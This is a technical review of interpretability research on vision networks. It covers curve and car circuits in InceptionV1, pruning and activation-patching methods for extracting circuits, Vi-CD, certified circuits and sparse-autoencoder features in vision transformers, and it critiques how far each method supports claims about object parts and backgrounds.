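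In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve-detecting units exhaustively, spending months on work they had expected to take a week. Every image they synthesized to activate the units contained curves, even when they pushed for variety. Curves they drew themselves raised one unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

The results for photographs were less clear. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no relevant curve. These groups matched the unit's strong responses well. But the unit responds in only 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that produced weak responses. When the researchers weighted each level of response by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves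 accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average output.

They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and have some evidence for this. For each response, they synthesised an image of the activity in the previous layer that had caused it, and these images often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But the check is partly circular. The unit's main inputs are early curve detectors, so an image built from its inputs will tend to contain curves.

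In the curve study, many of the photographs that excited the unit most were of clocks, so someone who had looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. The car unit could be mislabeled in the same way if it detects something that usually appears with a car. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the curve unit's response by several standard deviations, so the car and dog-head units could be fragile too, even if they have the right kind of weights and respond to the right kind of image.

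The handwritten curve circuit is perhaps the most convincing test, because it uses only the researchers' explanation of how curves are built. A short program followed that explanation to set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the resulting detectors approximate the originals across a range of sizes and orientations. If the explanation had left out something essential, the copy should have failed. No one in the project describes a handwritten circuit for a dog's head, which would need many more units and an explanation for each.

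Olah and colleagues acknowledge that drawn stimuli and tuning tests take a lot of effort for complex features. They argue that feature visualization and dataset examples together make quite a strong case, and that tracing the weights remains easy. This argument is reasonable for the claim that a unit detects dogs' heads in general, but weaker for claims about how the parts of the head must be arranged. Dataset photographs seldom show a rearranged head, and a feature visualization shows one image that excites the unit without showing how the response would change if the snout moved.

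Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes one further test of the dog circuit, outside the seven. He reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck unit caused the network to misclassify animals that face right, though the slides give no error rate. The result shows that the pathway affects the label and that its direction matters, which tracing weights could only suggest. It does not show how the network labels a right-facing animal whose features are out of order.

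### Fur or dog?

In the same talk, Olah asks how anyone could know that unit 4b:409 detects dogs' heads. It fires for photographs of dogs' heads, but it might be detecting snouts with a large receptive field, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah's answer is the feature visualization, which combines snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure "more like a dog head".

The eyes count against a pure fur detector, since the synthesis had no reason to add them if only fur mattered. They are weaker evidence about whether the arrangement of parts matters. *Zoom In* describes the visualization of one dog-head unit, which responds to several poses, as geometrically impossible but informative. A unit that accepts heads facing either way would likely produce an impossible head, because a single image can contain both orientations, but a unit that ignored arrangement could also produce one.

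When discussing whether different networks learn the same features, "Zoom In" points out that "a fur texture detector and a sophisticated dog body detector" could be highly correlated and still differ in important ways. The paper gives this as a reason to distrust correlations between features in different networks, but it applies equally to features within one network.

Tracing the weights helps, though less than the invented car units might suggest. InceptionV1 also has oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parted in a particular way, like hair on a head. Their response also depends on direction, but they detect a surface pattern. Structured weights therefore don't show that a unit assembles an object from its parts unless the unit's inputs are themselves parts.

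### What a three-input diagram leaves out

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, object that the car diagram shows only three kernels, the grids of weights that connect one unit to another, and leaves out every other connection into the car unit. They ask what justifies this choice and how much of the unit's behaviour would survive if only those three kernels remained. They also object that, even if the unit depends on windows, wheels and car bodies, the diagram doesn't explain how the network detects a wheel one layer earlier.

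The circuits researchers' own statements give the first objection some support. Voss and colleagues say that they usually look at the largest weights and do not know how much the many small ones matter. Olah estimated in the 2020 talk that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, so many of the omitted connections probably come from units that nobody has explained.

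Hamblin and colleagues wanted a method that would choose the connections automatically, trace them back to the pixels and measure what had been lost. They adapted pruning, a technique normally used to make networks smaller and faster. They keep at most κ kernels and set the rest to zero, trying to change the chosen unit's responses as little as possible. If f(x) is the unit's response to image x in the full network and g(x) is its response in the pruned one, they seek to minimise the sum of |f(x) − g(x)| over a set of images. The surviving kernels keep their original values because retraining, which is usually allowed when pruning for efficiency, could create a circuit that the original network did not contain.

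Trying every possible selection would take far too long, so the method scores each kernel and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The score that worked best, ActGrad, estimates how much the unit's response would change if a kernel's contribution were removed. If a is the value the kernel contributes at one position, and ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the response changes with a, then removing that value should change the response by about a × ∂f/∂a. ActGrad averages the absolute value of this product over all positions in the kernel's output, then adds up the averages from different images.

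Hamblin and colleagues measured how well a circuit preserved its unit's responses to 2,000 random ImageNet photographs, two from each category. Their score was the absolute value of the correlation between the unit's responses in the original network and its responses in the pruned one. A score of 1 means that rescaling and shifting the new responses recovers the original ones exactly.

They tested 60 randomly chosen units in each of five networks, including AlexNet and Inception. ActGrad and two related scores did about equally well, and all three beat the simpler method of keeping the kernels with the largest weights. This is a problem for hand-drawn diagrams, which generally start from the largest weights. A large weight may connect to a unit that seldom responds, or its effect may fade before it reaches the unit of interest.

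Some units could be pruned much further than others. In a version of AlexNet trained further to weaken unnecessary kernels, all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 after half of the relevant kernels were removed. With a fifth or fewer left, the correlation stayed high for some units and fell for others. When the method kept one kernel in a thousand, about 81 per cent of the circuits no longer had an unbroken path from the image to the unit, and these scored zero.

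The most striking success is conv3:56, a unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. In the full network, 12,864 kernels lead to it. Hamblin and colleagues cut these to 13, about 0.1 per cent, and the unit's responses still correlated highly with the originals. The whole circuit, from the pixels up, fits in one diagram. Its strongest path appears to detect a magenta dot just to the right of centre in the unit's receptive field, although the feature visualization from the full network looks like the result of a far more complicated process.

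The "wheel" and "window" units in the car circuit were named largely from feature visualizations, and conv3:56 shows that such an image can suggest a much richer feature than the unit mostly computes. A unit that seems to detect wheels may need little more than a dark ring against a light patch. If so, the car unit would still be sensitive to arrangement, because its weights would still favour rings below and something else above. But it would be detecting an arrangement of simple patterns that usually come with cars, and a person would not call all of these patterns parts.

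### Separate circuits within one unit

Pruning can also preserve a unit's response to one group of images at a time. Hamblin and colleagues tried this on an AlexNet unit that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned once to preserve its response to the terriers and once to preserve its response to the cylinders. As they removed more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other category well before its own. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers.

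As a control, they mixed the terriers and cylinders, split the mixture at random and pruned for each half. The two resulting circuits were nearly the same, so the earlier separation was not just a result of pruning on two different sets of photographs. Evidently, no hidden property shared by the terriers and cylinders explains the unit's response to both. The same procedure could in principle separate cars from dogs in the layer after mixed4c, though they did not try it there.

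A second experiment, on an AlexNet unit that responds to concentric circles, tests more directly whether circuits build objects from parts. The researchers showed the unit quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, then pruned the network to preserve the unit's response to one arc. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes in the same orientation, but not to arcs in other orientations. A circuit pruned for an arc of a different orientation shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. So the unit combines separate detectors for differently oriented pieces of a circle. It also has circuits that inhibit its response to right-angled corners, which helps it distinguish circles from squares.

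### How much of this carries over to the car

Hamblin and colleagues report no pruned circuit for the car unit, so their question about how much of its behaviour the three kernels preserve remains unanswered. Automatic methods can now extract circuits for whole categories, but a high score for such a circuit would not settle whether it depends on the arrangement of parts. A pruned circuit that had lost its sensitivity to position could still match the original on ordinary photographs of cars. With two photographs per category, cars would also make up few of the 2,000 images, so a correlation over the whole set could be high even if the circuit handled cars somewhat differently from the original.

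The scores can also miss important connections. Liu and colleagues studied a unit in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The unit was very active for images of a 3 but seemed to contribute almost nothing to the network's score for "3". They separated the 16,384 paths from the unit to that score and found strong positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled. ActGrad multiplies a contribution by its net effect on the target, so it would rank a kernel with cancelling paths as unimportant. Some of the connections omitted from circuits that rely on inhibition, such as the car circuit, may have cancelling paths.

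The weights firmly establish a narrower claim, that the car unit is not a plain bag-of-parts detector with respect to the units that feed it. The same input raises its response in one place and lowers it in another, and this pattern remains when all the incoming weights at each position are combined. Researchers could test the rest fairly easily by moving the wheels in photographs of cars and recording the wheel units, the car unit and the final label together.

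## How automatic methods decide what belongs to a circuit

Olah and colleagues decided by eye which connections to draw in the car circuit. Automatic methods leave that choice to a program, which makes it practical to extract circuits for many categories. People still have to decide which images represent a category, how to measure a component's effect, and how small an effect must be for the program to ignore it. These decisions limit what a circuit can contain and can exclude the background even when the network depends on it.

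### From a set of images to a circuit

The usual procedure starts with a set of images that share one concept, such as 50 photographs of zebras. Researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are units or larger components such as attention heads, and the edges are the connections between them. A program scores each node or edge by its effect on the output, keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit and switches off the rest. The researchers then check faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour.

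The simplest way to measure a component's effect is to set its output to zero and see how far the score for "zebra" falls. Activation patching instead replaces the output with the value the component produces for a second input, so only differences between the two inputs can affect the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences for a language model, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with Merkel or Biden. It misses any component that identifies the answer as a country, because that component does the same thing for both sentences.

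The choice of second input can change the findings substantially. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), a group of layers stood out clearly when the second input was a noisy copy of the first, but not when it was a sentence with different words.

Patching every edge separately takes one run of the network per edge. Even GPT-2 Small, a small language model, has around 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects in a few runs. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the rate at which the output changes, much as Hamblin and colleagues' ActGrad score does with a single activation. The variant EAP-IG averages that rate over several steps between the two inputs, which makes the estimates more stable.

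Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for such methods, measure faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, N is the whole network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with every component switched off. If the network scores 10, the circuit 8 and the empty circuit 2, then f = 6/8 = 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly as well as the network.

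Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want to find the components that improve performance, so for them a higher f is always better. Others want to reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes, so for them an f of 1.5 is as bad as 0.5. The second aim is the relevant one for detecting shortcuts, because a circuit that leaves out a misleading shortcut may be more accurate than the network but does not describe how the network behaves.

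### Concepts or channels as nodes

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses groups of similar image regions, or concepts, as nodes. It divides 50 images of a category into regions according to the network's own activations. It then runs each region through the network with the rest of the image blacked out and groups the regions that produce similar activations. To weight an edge, it shifts the earlier layer's activations towards the earlier concept and counts the share of the later concept's regions that move closer to that concept's average.

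In the graph for tow trucks in the network VGG16, wheels and patches of asphalt feed into a later concept, "wheel on the road". The last layer has one concept for trucks and another that covers roads, trees, people and the car being towed. A graph for jays in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) includes branches and green leaves as well as parts of birds. These graphs therefore include context, and Kowal and colleagues find that it contributes strongly to the final category.

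The graphs show less about how parts are arranged. The method averages a region's activations over all positions before grouping it, and an edge doesn't record where one concept lies relative to another. The edge from wheels to "wheel on the road" could come from a unit that responds only when the wheel is above the asphalt, or from one that responds to the two in any arrangement.

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) use individual channels as nodes and usually start from a single image. They take the channels whose response to that image is in the top 1 per cent across the dataset, then follow connections forward through the layers. They draw an edge between two channels if silencing the earlier one greatly reduces the later one's response and many of the same images strongly excite both.

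For a photograph of a scoreboard, this produced 17 circuits, including one for the sky. When Kwon and colleagues silenced the channels in their circuits, the class score fell by an average of 8.6 points across four networks, compared with 2.35 points for an equal number of random channels. But the method counts only reductions in the later channel's response, so its circuits can't contain inhibition. For the car unit in InceptionV1, it could show that wheels excite the unit but not that wheels in the wrong place inhibit it.

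### Vi-CD: testing one connection at a time

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) introduce Vi-CD in *Seeing Through Circuits*. Vi-CD applies activation patching to vision transformers, and they adapted it from a method Conmy and colleagues developed for language models. They tested Vi-CD on ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and on OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

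The nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any component is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. An edge is one term in that sum. To keep the number of edges manageable, Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a layer a shared input. A ViT-B with 12 layers of 12 heads then has roughly 2,000 edges.

For each category, they use 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. They pair each photograph with a copy in which a program has painted out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Vi-CD runs the network on both images and mixes the results, so that component v receives

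in(v) = Σ [ i · r(x) + (1 − i) · r(x̃) ]

The sum runs over all earlier components, where r(x) is a component's contribution for the original photograph x and r(x̃) is its contribution for the painted-out copy x̃. The indicator i is 1 if the component's edge to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, so edges in the circuit carry information from the original and all others carry information from the copy.

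The program starts with every edge in the circuit. It sets one edge to its painted-out value and measures how much the raw score for the target class drops. If the drop is below a threshold, the program leaves the edge out; otherwise it puts the edge back. It then tests the next edge, with all earlier removals still in place. Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each category, aiming for a small circuit that keeps more than 80 per cent of the original performance.

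On ViT-B, the circuits reached near-perfect accuracy for their categories with fewer than about 200 edges, less than 10 per cent of the total. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. So a small set of connections can carry nearly all the object information the network needs to label these photographs.

However, the accuracy figure covers only images of the target category, so a circuit that labelled every image "zebra" would score 100% on photographs of zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this in a separate test on OpenCLIP, where they merged the circuits for two categories and the merged circuit could tell them apart without further training. They also used circuits to reduce the effect of misleading words written on images.

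The circuits don't show what information their edges carry. An edge between an attention head and an MLP might carry a zebra's outline, its stripes or both, and someone would have to examine the activations to find out.

### Why repeated runs give different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each category, each from a different sample of 128 images. They compared these circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for the same category had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges each have a similarity of 0.6 if they share 150 edges.

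Some edges appeared in nearly every run, while edges from attention heads varied most. The circuits grew steadily more similar as the sample increased from 8 images to 128, so part of the variation comes from using too few images. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the rest largely to redundancy in the network, where several sets of edges can serve nearly the same function.

When edges are redundant, the pruning rule can keep different ones depending on the order in which it tests them. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the label. The program can remove the first one it tests because the other still produces the label, but it must then keep the second. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR gate and warn that a component can look unimportant when it is removed from a complete network if another takes over.

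This is a particular problem when testing whether a network relies on shape or texture. If a network can recognise a zebra either from the arrangement of its parts or from its stripes, Vi-CD may keep one route and discard the other. The circuit would still be faithful on ordinary photographs, so finding only one route would not show that the network lacks the other.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges compute different things. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, varying how common the words were. The circuits differed between word groups, but those found with one group also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The tests did find a difference in small models that the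 researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so the method can detect different computations.

The result may not hold for recognising animals, which is a much broader task than copying words. But the same approach would work with images. Researchers could run two zebra circuits on pictures with altered stripes or rearranged parts. If both circuits failed on the same pictures, the differences between their edges would matter little.

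Żukowska and colleagues also found that circuits for related categories overlap more. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share many edges, and the circuit for revolvers resembles those for rifles more than those for animals. This overlap shows that the network reuses connections for similar things, but not which similarity it relies on, since corgis have similar fur as well as similar shapes.

### What the comparison image removes

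The painted-out copy has the same background as the original, so an edge that carries only background information has the same value in both. Swapping the two values changes nothing, so the program prunes the edge. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want circuits for objects rather than for the backgrounds that happen to appear with them.

Suppose two edges supply all the evidence for "cow". One carries information about the animal and adds 3 to the score, and the other carries information about grass and adds 2, so a cow in a field scores 5. The table shows the effect of patching each edge separately, using different comparison images.

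| Comparison image | Patch the cow edge | Patch the grass edge | Resulting circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow painted out, field unchanged | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Cow edge only |
| Cow unchanged, field replaced by a beach | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Grass edge only |
| Cow painted out, field replaced by a beach | 0 + 2 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Both edges |

All three rows describe the same network. In the first row, the program drops the grass edge even though that edge supplies two-fifths of the score, so a circuit without grass is not evidence that the network ignores grass.

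The faithfulness test also can't detect when the network relies on the background. Edges outside a Vi-CD circuit carry activations from the painted-out copy, which still shows the field. The circuit in the first row therefore scores 3 + 2 = 5, the same as the full network. On a beach, "cow" would score only 3, and the network would mislabel the image if "camel" scored 4. Near-perfect accuracy in this test means that the circuit supplies enough information about the object when the usual background is present.

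It would help to know how often the network gives the right label for the painted-out copies alone, since this directly measures how well it can label images from the background without the object. Accuracy on those copies is also the natural value for m(∅) in the faithfulness formula, a baseline that plain accuracy doesn't subtract.

In a real network, object and background information are harder to separate. After a few layers of attention, a patch of grass may carry information about the cow. Some edges may respond only to a cow on grass, and these would change in both of the first two comparisons. The painting program may also leave a shadow or an odd patch where the cow stood. So although background edges tend to drop out of Vi-CD circuits, some may remain.

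The reverse comparison (the table's second row) keeps the object and replaces its background. An edge would survive only if changing the background changed what the edge carried and this lowered the score. If almost no edges survived, the network would hardly be using context for that category, at least for the backgrounds tested. If many survived, researchers could check whether they overlap with the object circuit or form a separate route. Żukowska and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it should be feasible because their painted-out images come from ForAug, a dataset designed for recombining objects and backgrounds.

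Painting out an object removes its outline, texture, parts and their arrangement together. The method can keep circuit edges that carry any of these, so the circuit can't show which of them the network uses. A comparison image would need the same parts in different places to isolate arrangement, or the same object with a different surface to isolate texture. Such pairs are hard to make. *Beyond Patching* notes that even in language, researchers can easily build matched pairs only for sentences that follow a template, not for more natural behaviour.

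### Voting on what belongs

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the instability by keeping only components that a method selects repeatedly. The procedure works with any method that turns a set of images into a circuit. In the main experiments on images, that method ranks a ResNet's 3,840 candidate channels by their relevance to a category and keeps the top fraction in each of four blocks.

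Anani and colleagues start with 50 photographs of a category and delete each one with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20. They then run the circuit method on the remaining photographs. They do this 1,000 times in all, making new random deletions from the full set each time. They certify a channel as part of the circuit if the evidence shows that the method selects it more than 95 per cent of the time, and as outside the circuit if the evidence shows that the method leaves it out more than 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the procedure abstains, and the channel stays out of the final circuit. Because they reuse calculations, the whole procedure takes about 2.4 times as long as a single ordinary run.

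The procedure comes with a guarantee about edits to the set of photographs, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph. The number of edits it covers is the radius

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

where τ is the voting threshold, p is the probability of deletion and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r = 1.

To see why the formula works, suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60 per cent of the runs, the random deletion removes that photograph, so the replacement makes no difference. At worst, the vote changes in all of the other 40 per cent. A channel with 95 per cent of the votes would still have at least 55 per cent, which is a majority. After two replacements, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of runs would certainly be unaffected, so the channel could lose its majority.

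Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged within this radius, but their proof shows only that each certified channel keeps its majority. That majority could still fall below 95 per cent. In the worst case above, a new run on the edited photographs would give 55 per cent, and the method would abstain.

A higher deletion rate gives a larger radius. With p = 0.99, the radius is 59, but deletion leaves an average of only 0.5 photographs out of 50, and the circuits become much less accurate. With 1,000 photographs, about ten remain, and circuits with that radius beat the ordinary ones on all five sets of test images.

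### What the accuracy gains mean

Anani and colleagues extracted circuits for 100 categories and switched off every channel outside each circuit. They then measured how often the circuit alone correctly labeled images of its own category. The table shows the percentages for ResNet-101, with each kind of circuit at its best size.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
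|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside ImageNet's categories | 81 | 93 | 98 |

The certified circuits were also smaller, using 34 per cent of the channels on ImageNet, compared with 70 per cent for the ordinary circuits. The ImageNet test used the same photographs as the channel selection, and ImageNet-C consists of artificially degraded ImageNet photographs, so only the other three tests used entirely new images.

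The rise from 7 to 94 per cent on ImageNet-A does not by itself show greater robustness, because the two numbers measure different abilities. The full network has to choose among 1,000 categories. A crocodile circuit has lost many of the channels that support other answers, and it is tested only on images of crocodiles, so it could score 100 per cent by answering "crocodile" every time.

The ImageNet-O results call for the same caution. The objects in ImageNet-O belong to none of ImageNet's categories, so every ImageNet label is wrong for them. A score of 98 per cent there can only mean that the circuits readily predict their own category. Running each crocodile circuit on images of logs, lizards and boats would show how often it wrongly predicts a crocodile.

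A circuit that is more accurate than the network is also less faithful, in the sense that it doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour. If we use accuracy as m and assume the empty circuit scores zero, the certified circuits have f = 0.94/0.07 ≈ 13 on ImageNet-A, whereas a faithful copy would have f = 1. Żukowska and colleagues' definition doesn't rule this out, because it only limits how much worse than the network a circuit can be.

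Comparing certified with ordinary circuits is fairer because both undergo the same test, though a circuit with fewer competing channels still has an advantage. Voting alone doesn't explain the difference. When Anani and colleagues kept every channel with more than half the votes, the circuits did better than ordinary ones but clearly worse than those with the 95 per cent threshold. But on the transformer ViT-B/16, the best certified and ordinary circuits differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. The large gains may depend on the ResNet architecture or on how the method chose its channels.

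### Stable does not mean relevant

The ordinary circuit for African crocodiles included a unit that responds to birds. The certified circuit abstained on that unit and kept units for features such as teeth, and its accuracy rose to 94 per cent. The certified circuit for digital watches kept units for watch faces and dropped some for hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues conclude that unstable components are often spurious and that certified circuits capture the concept better.

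The bird unit fits this explanation if birds appear in only a few of the crocodile photographs. Suppose they appear in 3 of the 50, and the method selects the bird unit whenever at least one of these survives the deletions. The chance of selection is then 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent, which is too low to certify the unit. If birds appeared in 10 photographs, the chance would rise to 99.4 per cent and the method would certify the unit, even though birds are not part of crocodiles.

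A background that appears in every photograph is even more stable. If all 50 crocodiles are in or beside water, every sample contains water, however many photographs the program deletes. If the network relies on water to recognise crocodiles, the channel that responds to water will score highly each time and win nearly every vote, so the procedure would include the shortcut in the circuit.

Instability is an equally unreliable sign of irrelevance. A unit that detects the underside of a crocodile might matter in only two or three photographs, so the procedure would probably drop it. Voting measures how consistently a method selects a component using a particular set of images. Anani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to the concept dataset and to the kinds of edits they consider.

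Some better evidence comes from a different experiment, in which they extracted circuits again from the shifted test images and compared them with the ImageNet circuits. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones, including on OOD-CV, which places objects in new surroundings. A unit that responds to an ImageNet background should be less likely to reappear in a circuit extracted from OOD-CV. But OOD-CV covers only six of the categories, and some backgrounds may appear in both datasets.

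The vote would be more informative if the photographs had deliberately varied backgrounds. If each crocodile appeared in a different setting, a unit that responds to water would matter in only a few photographs, and the procedure would probably abstain on it. The resulting circuit would still describe only the varied set, so researchers would need a second circuit from ordinary photographs to see whether the network normally uses water.

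Combining the two methods would not by itself solve the problem. The voting procedure works with any circuit method, so researchers could run Vi-CD on each random sample. But an edge that carried only background information would be dropped nearly every time, because the two images in each pair have the same background. The vote would then certify the edge as outside the circuit, however much the network relied on it.

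## Object-part features in vision transformers

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs, such as those Żukowska and colleagues extracted, don't show what information their connections carry, and many single units in a transformer respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to split a transformer's activations into features that people can inspect. Some of these features seem to detect parts of objects, such as an animal's forehead or a teapot's handle. It is harder to show that the network uses those parts to recognise the object.

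### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

One detailed study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), covers every layer of three transformers. The first learned from ImageNet's labels, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. For each layer, the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on the vectors in the residual stream. Given the vector x for one patch, the autoencoder computes

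z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The learned vector b_pre is a common starting point, so the features only have to describe how a patch differs from it. Each row of the matrix W_enc produces one feature's score for the patch. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, giving the activations z. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The autoencoder rebuilds the patch's vector by multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results to b_pre. For example, if k is 2 and four features score 5, 0.3, 3 and 1, TopK keeps only the first and third. The rebuilt vector x̂ is b_pre plus 5 times the first direction plus 3 times the third.

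Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂, ‖x − x̂‖². A second, smaller term in the loss trains features that have stopped responding to account for some of the remaining error, which brings them back into use. Neither term refers to parts or objects, so a feature for foreheads will appear only if it helps to describe many patches using few features for each.

A standard sparse autoencoder processes each patch separately, although most objects cover many neighbouring patches. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that this often splits one visual concept among several features. A map of one feature's activity then has holes where it should cover the object. Suppressing one "wheel" feature may therefore leave much of the network's representation of the wheel intact, so a weak effect doesn't rule out that the network uses wheels. The paper proposes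 an autoencoder that takes neighbouring patches into account.

### From colours to foreheads

The researchers examined 200 features in each layer of each network, 6,600 in all, and named them mainly from the patches and photographs that activated them most. In the early layers, many features respond to colours, lines and other patterns inside a single patch. One responds to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner is split across several patches. Later layers have more features for objects and parts of objects. One in layer 5 (counting from 0) responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

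A patch of forehead contains little except fur or skin, so this feature probably depends on the face around it. It might activate only when there are eyes just below, or any animal face nearby might be enough. Ordinary photographs can't show which is true. The study's totals also don't show how common part features are, because its "object" category includes the sky and whole dogs as well as dogs' noses.

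People find these features easier to interpret than single units. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field preferred the features in every layer.

The evidence is stronger for curve detectors. The researchers drew curves at many angles and found that each detector in an early layer of the label-trained network responded to a particular angle, and that together the detectors covered the full circle. They describe no similar test with drawn images for the forehead feature. They also traced the circuit behind a detector for the upper half of a curve in the same network. Features for colour contrast lead to a line detector, line detectors lead to a simpler curve detector, and lines and curves then combine. This circuit closely resembles the curve circuit in InceptionV1, even though the two networks have very different designs.

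### Linking the features into circuits

The residual replacement model treats these features as nodes and connects the features of neighbouring layers. It follows the residual stream and does not represent attention heads separately. The importance of a connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u − u′)

The first factor is how fast m, the target class's score minus the average score of all classes, changes with the later feature. The second is how fast the later feature changes with the earlier one. The third, u − u′, is the earlier feature's activation on this image minus its median activation across the dataset. Suppose each unit of a face feature adds 3 to m for the class "tabby", each unit of a whisker feature adds 0.5 to the face feature, and the whisker feature is 2 above its median. The importance is then 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

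The program first selects the k features in the last layer that matter most to the class. It then moves back one layer at a time, keeping the k features in each layer that connect most strongly to those already selected. The researchers also correct the rates of change, which are noisy in transformers, and this raised faithfulness from 74 to 94 per cent in the network trained on labels.

The researchers evaluated the circuits in three ways, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness uses the same formula as in Mueller and colleagues' tests. Completeness is the share of performance that remains when the circuit is removed, and they report 1 minus this value. Causality is the average fraction by which suppressing the circuit's features in an earlier layer weakens its later features.

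| Measure (per cent) | Trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 27.0–30.2 |
| 1 − completeness | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 78.1–90.1 |
| Causality | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 31.1–35.6 |

Random circuits also do well on completeness, so high completeness scores mean little. The difference in faithfulness is much more convincing. However, each score summarises circuits of many sizes, from none of the features to all of them. The diagrams that people read keep only three features per layer, and their faithfulness could be very different.

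Several of these diagrams do contain parts. In the circuit for a photograph of a tabby cat, features for whiskers and an eye lead to a feature for a cat's face, but stripes and fur also contribute strongly to the final "tabby" feature. For a teapot, the handle and body appear in the later layers, after features for its greyish colour and shiny highlights. The final feature for a freight car depends on a container, wheels and graffiti, because ImageNet's freight cars often have graffiti. Researchers can suppress the graffiti feature to correct the classifier. All three circuits mix parts with other evidence. Each describes a single photograph, and the researchers note that the model may use different routes for two images of the same category.

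### What averaging over patches removes

The researchers average each feature's activation over all the patches to keep the circuits readable. In an image with 196 patches, one connection between two features then represents 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs of patches. They argue that many patches carry similar information, and the averaging lets them compute the connections for an image in a few seconds. They acknowledge that some of the lost interactions may be important.

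This is a serious loss for studying how parts are arranged. Suppose someone edits the photograph of the tabby so that its whiskers are above its eyes. If the whisker and eye features respond as strongly as before, their averages stay the same. The connection from whiskers to face might weaken, because its importance is calculated by running the real network on the edited image. But the circuit for the original photograph doesn't show whether it would, so the diagram could look the same for a network that needs whiskers below the eyes and for one that accepts them anywhere. The grids of weights in InceptionV1, by contrast, show where each part should be.

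The features themselves can restore some information about position. In the early layers, the researchers found features that respond to particular rows, columns or patches, whatever the image contains. These help build a feature for the left side of an object. A circuit with such a feature shows that the network uses position, but the circuit still doesn't record where two parts lie relative to each other.

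### Where a feature is active and what causes it

Because attention mixes information between patches, the patch where a feature is most active may not contain what activated it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives several examples from CLIP. One feature, which they call "roaring face", depends on eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, though it might seem to detect only the mouth.

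Mislabeling this feature could lead to a wrong account of the circuit. If it were labeled "open mouth" in a circuit for lions, the diagram would seem to show the network building a lion from one of its parts, even though the feature depends on much of the face.

The mismatch is even greater in one image, where a feature that Han and colleagues call "despair" is most active on a patch of floor in the background. Spilled pills elsewhere in the image cause this activation, but only when a frowning face is also present.

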